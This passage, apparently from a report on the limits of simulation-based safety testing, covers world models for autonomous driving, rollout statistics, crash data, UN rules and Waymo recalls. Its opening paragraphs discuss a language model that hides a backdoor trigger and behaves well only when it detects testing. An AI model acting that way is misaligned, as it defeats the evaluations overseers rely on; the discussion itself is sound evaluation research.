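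Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, in which a model looks for clues that it is being tested and behaves well only during tests. The clue could be any difference between the simulated environment and the real one. They suggest estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability.

That would be difficult. If the inputs are random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that the five-token code appears at a given position is about 3 in 10²⁴, far below the one in a billion that Iterative Unalignment has reached. If random text also caused the same failure by accident once in a trillion inputs, accidental failures would outnumber triggered ones by hundreds of billions to one. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could never meet it by accident.

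More realistic inputs would help with ordinary triggers, such as a date or a company's name. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release. Once someone has found a trigger, reweighting can measure how often the agent fails when it is present, and usage records can show how often it has appeared. But an attacker who learns the trigger can use it at will, so its past frequency no longer indicates the risk.

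## What simulated rollouts can show about risk in the real world

A tester who runs a driving policy in a world model samples from an imitation of the street, whereas a developer can sample from a language-model agent itself. Even a perfect count of the tester's rollouts may therefore misstate the risk on the real street. Safe rollouts alone put almost no upper limit on a rare real risk. They become useful when the tester also has real data on how often the hazard occurs and how often the model predicts its outcome correctly.

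### A gap that more rollouts can't close

Let P be the real distribution of what happens near the van, and Q the model's. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The real probability of a collision is therefore at most Q(collision) + TV, where Q(collision) is the model's collision probability and TV is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the real one. Suppose that distance is 1 in 1,000 and three million rollouts contain no collision. By the rule of three, the model's collision probability is below one in a million with 95% confidence, but the real probability could still be slightly above 1 in 1,000. Even a billion rollouts without a collision would barely lower that limit, because more rollouts don't reduce the distance.

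A distance of 1 in 1,000 from reality would be a remarkable achievement for a world model. But a model that showed an empty street whenever a child should step out, and was otherwise perfect, would have a distance of only 1 in 10,000. No general score for video quality would reveal the fault.

This is a worst case, and a model may well be more accurate about collisions than about other things, but this is hard to check. The distance over whole videos is usually large. For example, if a program can tell generated clips from real ones three times out of four, in an equal mix of the two, the distance is at least 0.5. Much of that may come from harmless details such as the texture of leaves. If the tester considers only whether a collision happened, the distance becomes the difference between the real and modelled collision rates, which the tester still doesn't know.

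Counting real passes doesn't help much, because the tester needs three million without a collision to show that the real collision rate is below one in a million. If the policy was driving, those passes are enough to show this without a world model. Recordings of human drivers are easier to collect and can be reused for every new policy, but they don't show how other road users respond to a policy that drives differently.

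Small errors also add up over a rollout. If each chunk's distribution differs from the real one by at most δ, whatever came before it, the distribution of fifteen-chunk rollouts can differ from the real one by up to 15δ. An error of 1 in 10,000 per chunk could become 15 in 10,000 per rollout.

SUMO, an older, hand-written traffic simulator that is still widely used, gives an extreme example. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) compared it with a simulator matched to recorded driving. The same driving program ran five million times in each, covering about 1.2 million miles per simulator. It had no accidents in SUMO, because SUMO's designers had built it to be free of accidents. In the other simulator it had 276, or about 55 per million runs. Applying the rule of three to SUMO's result gives an upper limit of 0.6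 accidents per million runs, about 90 times lower than the rate in the other simulator.

A limit on the ratio between the two probabilities would be far more useful than a limit on the difference. If real collisions were never more than ten times as likely as modelled ones, 30 million clean rollouts would be enough to put the real rate below one in a million. To justify a factor of ten, the tester has to show that the model reproduces a good share of real collisions of every relevant kind. Crash recordings are much better for this than recordings of random driving, because each one tests the model on a real collision.

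### What a single rollout is worth

The crash recordings used to test Vista and the neutral world model give a rough idea of how strong such evidence is. By Bayes' rule, a rollout changes the odds that a situation is safe as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this rollout if safe) / (chance of this rollout if dangerous)

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* compares Vista's rollouts from dangerous clips, which are half a second from a real collision, with its rollouts from safe clips, which are uneventful and come from the same dashcam collection. Vista generated a collision for 9% of the dangerous clips and 2% of the safe ones. Since 91% of the dangerous clips and 98% of the safe ones led to rollouts without a collision, a collision-free rollout is almost no evidence that a situation is safe.

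| Model | Clean rollout favours "safe" by | Generated collision favours "danger" by |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.98/0.91, or 1.08 to 1 | 0.09/0.02, or 4.5 to 1 |
| GEM | 0.98/0.88, or 1.11 to 1 | 0.12/0.02, or 6 to 1 |
| Neutral world model | 0.92/0.14, or 6.6 to 1 | 0.86/0.08, or about 11 to 1 |

If a tester initially puts the chance of a collision at 10%, a collision-free rollout from Vista lowers that estimate to 9.3%, and one from the neutral world model lowers it to 1.7%. A generated collision instead raises the estimate to 33% with Vista and 54% with the neutral world model, so a collision is worth examining even when it comes from an optimistic model.

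The share of real collisions a model misses limits how much a clean rollout can lower a risk estimate. Even with no false collisions, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by this miss rate, a limit of 1.1 for Vista and 7.1 for the neutral world model. Lowering a risk estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 would take a ratio of about 1,000, which requires a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. To show a miss rate that low, a model would have to reproduce about 3,000 real crashes without missing any. The validation part of the dashcam collection yielded 733 crash clips. Reproducing all of them would show a miss rate below about 0.4%, which supports a ratio of roughly 240 at best.

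Multiplying the ratios from ten rollouts is valid only if each rollout has an independent 14% chance of missing a real collision. For the neutral world model, this would give odds of 150 million to one, which is absurd. If the model always misses the same 14% of situations, ten clean rollouts provide no more evidence than one. The test used only one video per starting point, so it can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

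The rates are also uncertain. Vista's 2% is one clip out of 50, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. With recall held at 9%, a collision generated by Vista could have a likelihood ratio of 25 to 1 or be no evidence at all. It is much more certain that Vista's clean rollouts are weak evidence, because that depends mostly on its low recall. For the neutral world model, the uncertainty in recall alone puts the likelihood ratio for a clean rollout between about 4 and 10.

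A bigger assumption is that every situation is either about to end in a crash or uneventful. Policy tests contain many near-misses, and a model that generates collisions for 86% of crashes may also do so for half the near-misses. A generated collision would then be only 1.7 times as likely for a crash as for a near-miss. Real tests also start earlier than half a second before impact and don't give the model the car's recorded path, which may have hinted at the crash. Both differences probably make the ratios in the table too favourable.

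### Splitting the risk into exposure and failure

The best case for simulated evidence doesn't ask the world model how often hazards occur. It splits the risk into two factors:

P(collision with a child) = P(a child steps out) × P(the policy hits her | she steps out)

The first factor, exposure, comes from real recordings. The second is how often the policy fails when the hazard is present, which the tester can measure in thousands of staged or simulated cases that all include a child.

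In the van example a child steps out in 1 pass in 10,000. A million recorded passes would contain about 100 such children, enough to say with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1.2 in 10,000. The tester then makes a child step out in 3,000 test cases. If the policy avoids her every time, its failure rate in such cases is below 1 in 1,000, and the risk per pass is below

(1.2/10,000) × (1/1,000) = 1.2 in 10 million

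with at least 92% confidence, allowing for the chance that either factor's limit is wrong. Direct testing would need about 25 million clean passes to reach the same figure. When the developer releases a new version, the tester repeats only the 3,000 cases and keeps the exposure data.

The split also reduces the effect of the simulator's errors. If the simulator's probability of a collision once the child has stepped out is wrong by at most 1 percentage point, multiplying by the exposure means that the error changes the estimated risk per pass by at most one in a million. The tester could also check for an error of that size by staging about 300 runs with a dummy. If every run ended the same way in the simulator, that would be enough to put the share of disagreements below 1%.

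An optimistic world model would fail this check badly. If it shows only 9% of the real collisions, 3,000 clean cases put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the real failure rate, compared with 0.1% for a perfect model. If it shows 86% of them, the bound is 0.12%.

The simulated cases have to resemble real ones in how fast the children move and how far away the car is when they appear. Some children run and some dawdle, and some appear when the car is too close to stop. If the tester draws the distances and speeds from the 100 recorded children, the tests cover common cases well but will probably miss an approach that only one child in 1,000 takes. Each test should also begin before the car reaches the van, so that the policy gets credit for slowing down in advance.

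Exposure also depends partly on the policy. A policy that takes a short cut past a school meets more children than one that stays on the main road. Pedestrians may also step out more readily once they learn that driverless cars usually stop. The recordings should therefore come from the streets and times in which the policy will drive, and the tester should update the exposure figure after release.

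### Hazards that aren't on the list

A total risk figure requires adding up all the hazards:

total risk = Σ P(hazard) × P(failure | hazard) + P(unlisted hazard) × P(failure | unlisted hazard)

The sum covers whatever the tester thought of. Nobody has tested the policy on the last term.

The Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, can at least give the exposure to unlisted hazards. If a million recorded passes include 20 kinds of hazard that each occur only once, the next pass has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of containing a new kind. Without any tests on these hazards, a cautious tester has to allow for the policy failing every time, which makes the last term about 170 times as large as the limit for the child. Even if the policy failed in only one in 20 of these cases, the unlisted hazards would carry about eight times as much risk as that limit,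 and another 3,000 tests with a child would not reduce that risk.

A generative model can help lengthen the list of hazards. An engineer who asks for strange street scenes may recognise one as a real danger that nobody had considered. But a model's ability to generate a scene is no evidence that it happens, and the engineer still needs records to estimate exposure to it. Ma and colleagues make the same distinction in their proposal for risk-informed world models. They would keep only futures supported by observation, valid past experience or limited changes to a known scene.

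They also suggest dealing with unlisted hazards while the car is driving. The system would check whether its evidence supports the next action and, if not, change the plan, creep forward for a better view, wait or give up the manoeuvre. This could reduce the failure rate for hazards that nobody named in advance, provided that the car detects something unusual. Waymo describes a related safeguard in its cars, a separate onboard system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A tester can estimate how well such safeguards work by keeping some known hazards out of development and using them only in the final test. That gives a failure rate for hazards new to the policy, but only ones that somebody was able to think of.

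### Fitting a simulator to crash records

When other drivers' mistakes cause the danger, the simulator has to generate both the mistakes and their consequences at realistic rates. One way is to adjust the simulator until its crashes match recorded crashes.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does so through human errors. Each type of error i has a probability p_i, and a table of numbers A_ki, based on studies of what causes crashes, gives the contribution of error i to crashes of type k. The method assumes that

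simulated frequency of crash type k = Σ A_ki · p_i

and looks for the error probabilities that bring these frequencies closest to the real ones. If crashes at junctions are half as common as they should be, the program might double the probability that a driver fails to yield. That may also produce extra crashes of another type, so the program has to adjust all the probabilities together. The straight-line relationship holds only for small changes, so it then runs the simulation again and repeats the adjustment.

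Matching the totals doesn't guarantee the right mixture of errors. If there are more types of error than types of crash, several different mixtures can produce the same crash frequencies. These mixtures may not be equally dangerous for an automated car, which could be good at handling drivers who brake late but not those who drift out of their lane.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes NeuralNDE, a roundabout simulator that uses a different correction. A neural network predicts the movements of all the vehicles, 0.4 seconds at a time. It is accurate in ordinary traffic, but in dangerous moments its small errors produce far too many crashes, the opposite of Vista's problem. When a conflict is coming, a random draw therefore determines whether a second component lets it happen. If not, another network changes the vehicles' movements to avoid it.

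The researchers tuned the probability of letting a conflict happen so that the simulator would fit real crash statistics, including the crash rate and the mix of crash types. The close match to the real crash rate, described earlier, therefore mostly shows that the tuning worked. They ran about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic for the crash figures, and they also found that the simulated near-misses resembled recorded ones. The simulator's results on quantities such as the gaps between vehicles in near-misses are more informative if the researchers didn't use them for tuning.

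This approach needs many crashes to match. The roundabout, in Ann Arbor, had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Its rate of 1.21 crashes per 10,000 km is about 195 times the researchers' average for human drivers, one crash per million miles, though that average covers all kinds of road. Most streets have too few crashes for reliable tuning, and deaths are rarer still. The researchers also built a version for a German roundabout but used it to check only normal driving.

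A stronger test would be to tune the simulator on the crashes from one roundabout and then predict the number and types of crashes at another. Even a correct prediction would not show how people drive around an automated car.

### Pairing simulated trials with real ones

Instead of tuning the simulator, a tester can measure its error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran a robot policy on the same tasks in reality and in simulation, then added many more simulated trials. In its simplest form, their estimate is

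average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs + average simulated score over the extra trials

If the policy scores 0.60 in reality and 0.70 in simulation on the paired tasks, the simulator overestimates its score by 0.10. Subtracting this error from an average of 0.72 over the extra simulations gives an estimate of 0.62 for the real score. The simulator can be wrong by any amount without biasing the result, as long as the paired tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter.

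The main experiment used about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. With 60 objects tested on the real robot, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.160. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken roughly 80 objects, so the simulations reduced the robot work by about a quarter.

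The saving depends on how well simulated scores track real ones. The correlation was 0.72 in that experiment. For a second, more general policy it was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers dropped the hardest starting position for this second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation didn't help at all. Some arithmetic shows why. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

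2(1 − ρ)σ²

which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the correction adds more noise than the simulations remove.

Extra simulations also soon stop helping much. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval was close to its narrowest after about 5,000. Only more real trials could reduce the remaining uncertainty, which was about the simulator's error. Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing real trials where simulation and reality seem to differ most.

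This limit is severe for rare failures. If 60 paired trials all succeed both in the simulator and on the real robot, the robot could still fail in up to 5% of tasks that the simulator shows as successes. Running a million simulations without a failure wouldn't change that 5%. Pairing is therefore a good way to correct an average, such as the Veo evaluator's overly low success rates, but 60 robot trials are too few to certify a one-in-a-million failure rate.

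The 5% limit is more useful when combined with exposure. If the 60 pairs all involve a child stepping out, and that happens in only 1 pass in 10,000, the risk is at most about 5 in a million passes. A developer can easily run 60 tests with a dummy, and 3,000 would lower the limit to 1 in 10 million.

Badithela and colleagues used a conventional physics simulator, but they recommend measuring the same correlation for video world models, which are quicker to set up for a new task. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* already has paired results for 80 combinations of scene and instruction, so its team could measure the correlation for ordinary tasks without running any new robot trials.

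### Safety cases and the new UN rules

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Simulation can support several steps of the argument, but some steps require a much better simulator than others.

Waymo calls simulation one of the three pillars of its approach to safe AI. Its engineers use it to find rare problems before the cars meet them, to train the policy, and to check what would have happened if the car had acted differently. But the company bases its claim that its cars make roads safer on their record on real roads. This is sensible, because even a very long simulated record without failures would be weak evidence about real roads. Waymo's cars cover tens of billions of simulated miles. If 30 billion of those miles were free of failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one failure per 10 billion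 miles, but that limit would apply to the simulator and provide almost no information about the failure rate on real roads.

Regulators now ask developers to justify their simulators. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The manufacturer must present a safety case and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, which requires virtual, track and road tests and monitoring after release. According to UN News (2026), test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria.

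The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relies on assurance of the whole process instead of explicit performance figures. This leaves room for different technologies, but somebody has to judge whether a simulator is credible enough for a given claim. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, was more specific. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that developers seeking approval under it have to show that their simulation correlates with physical tests within the intended area of use. EU law, published on EUR-Lex, also sets criteria for judging results from virtual tools.

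Correlation with physical tests is a good requirement for ordinary braking and steering, but it is too weak for rare collisions, because a simulator can rank every test correctly and still show most crashes ending safely. An assessor could ask for three more numbers: the share of real crashes the simulator reproduces, the share of real near-misses it turns into crashes, and how long before impact those tests began. Developers would have to report these numbers separately for pedestrians, other vehicles and any other hazard the safety case covers.

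### Floods and construction zones

Two recalls in 2026 show how a fleet with extensive simulated and real driving can fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on May 6, covers 3,791 vehicles. On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

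The cause field in the filing is blank, so the filing provides no evidence linking the failure to the flooded street in Waymo's February demonstration.

Waymo first reduced exposure. On the day of the incident, it added restrictions on driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This would have lowered the total risk even if the policy remained just as likely to fail when it reached such a flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the filing.

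The second recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11, and five more such events followed on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

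The remedy addressed both factors. New software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one, and operational changes help keep cars out of planned zones. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and all affected vehicles had the new software by June 29.

Twelve of the thirteen cars that entered construction zones did so on just two days. The cars in a fleet run nearly the same software, so if one mishandles a road closure, every car that follows can make the same mistake until somebody intervenes. If each closure counts as one independent test, the record contains far fewer tests than the number of cars or miles suggests. A tester therefore needs rollouts of many different closures rather than thousands of rollouts of the same one.

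A simulator that gives the policy the correct positions of all the cones can't reveal that the car fails to recognise them, though it could still reveal that the policy prioritises the wrong hazard. To test recognition, the simulator has to generate realistic camera and lidar data.

Waymo could use these failures to test its world model. It would run the old driving software in a version of the model from before April, which can't have been trained on the incidents. The test would cover the approaches to these closures and to others that the same software handled correctly. If the old software enters the closed lanes where the real cars did and stays out of the others, clean rollouts with the new software are some evidence that the repair works. If the old software also stays out of the lanes where the real cars went wrong, the clean rollouts are very weak evidence.
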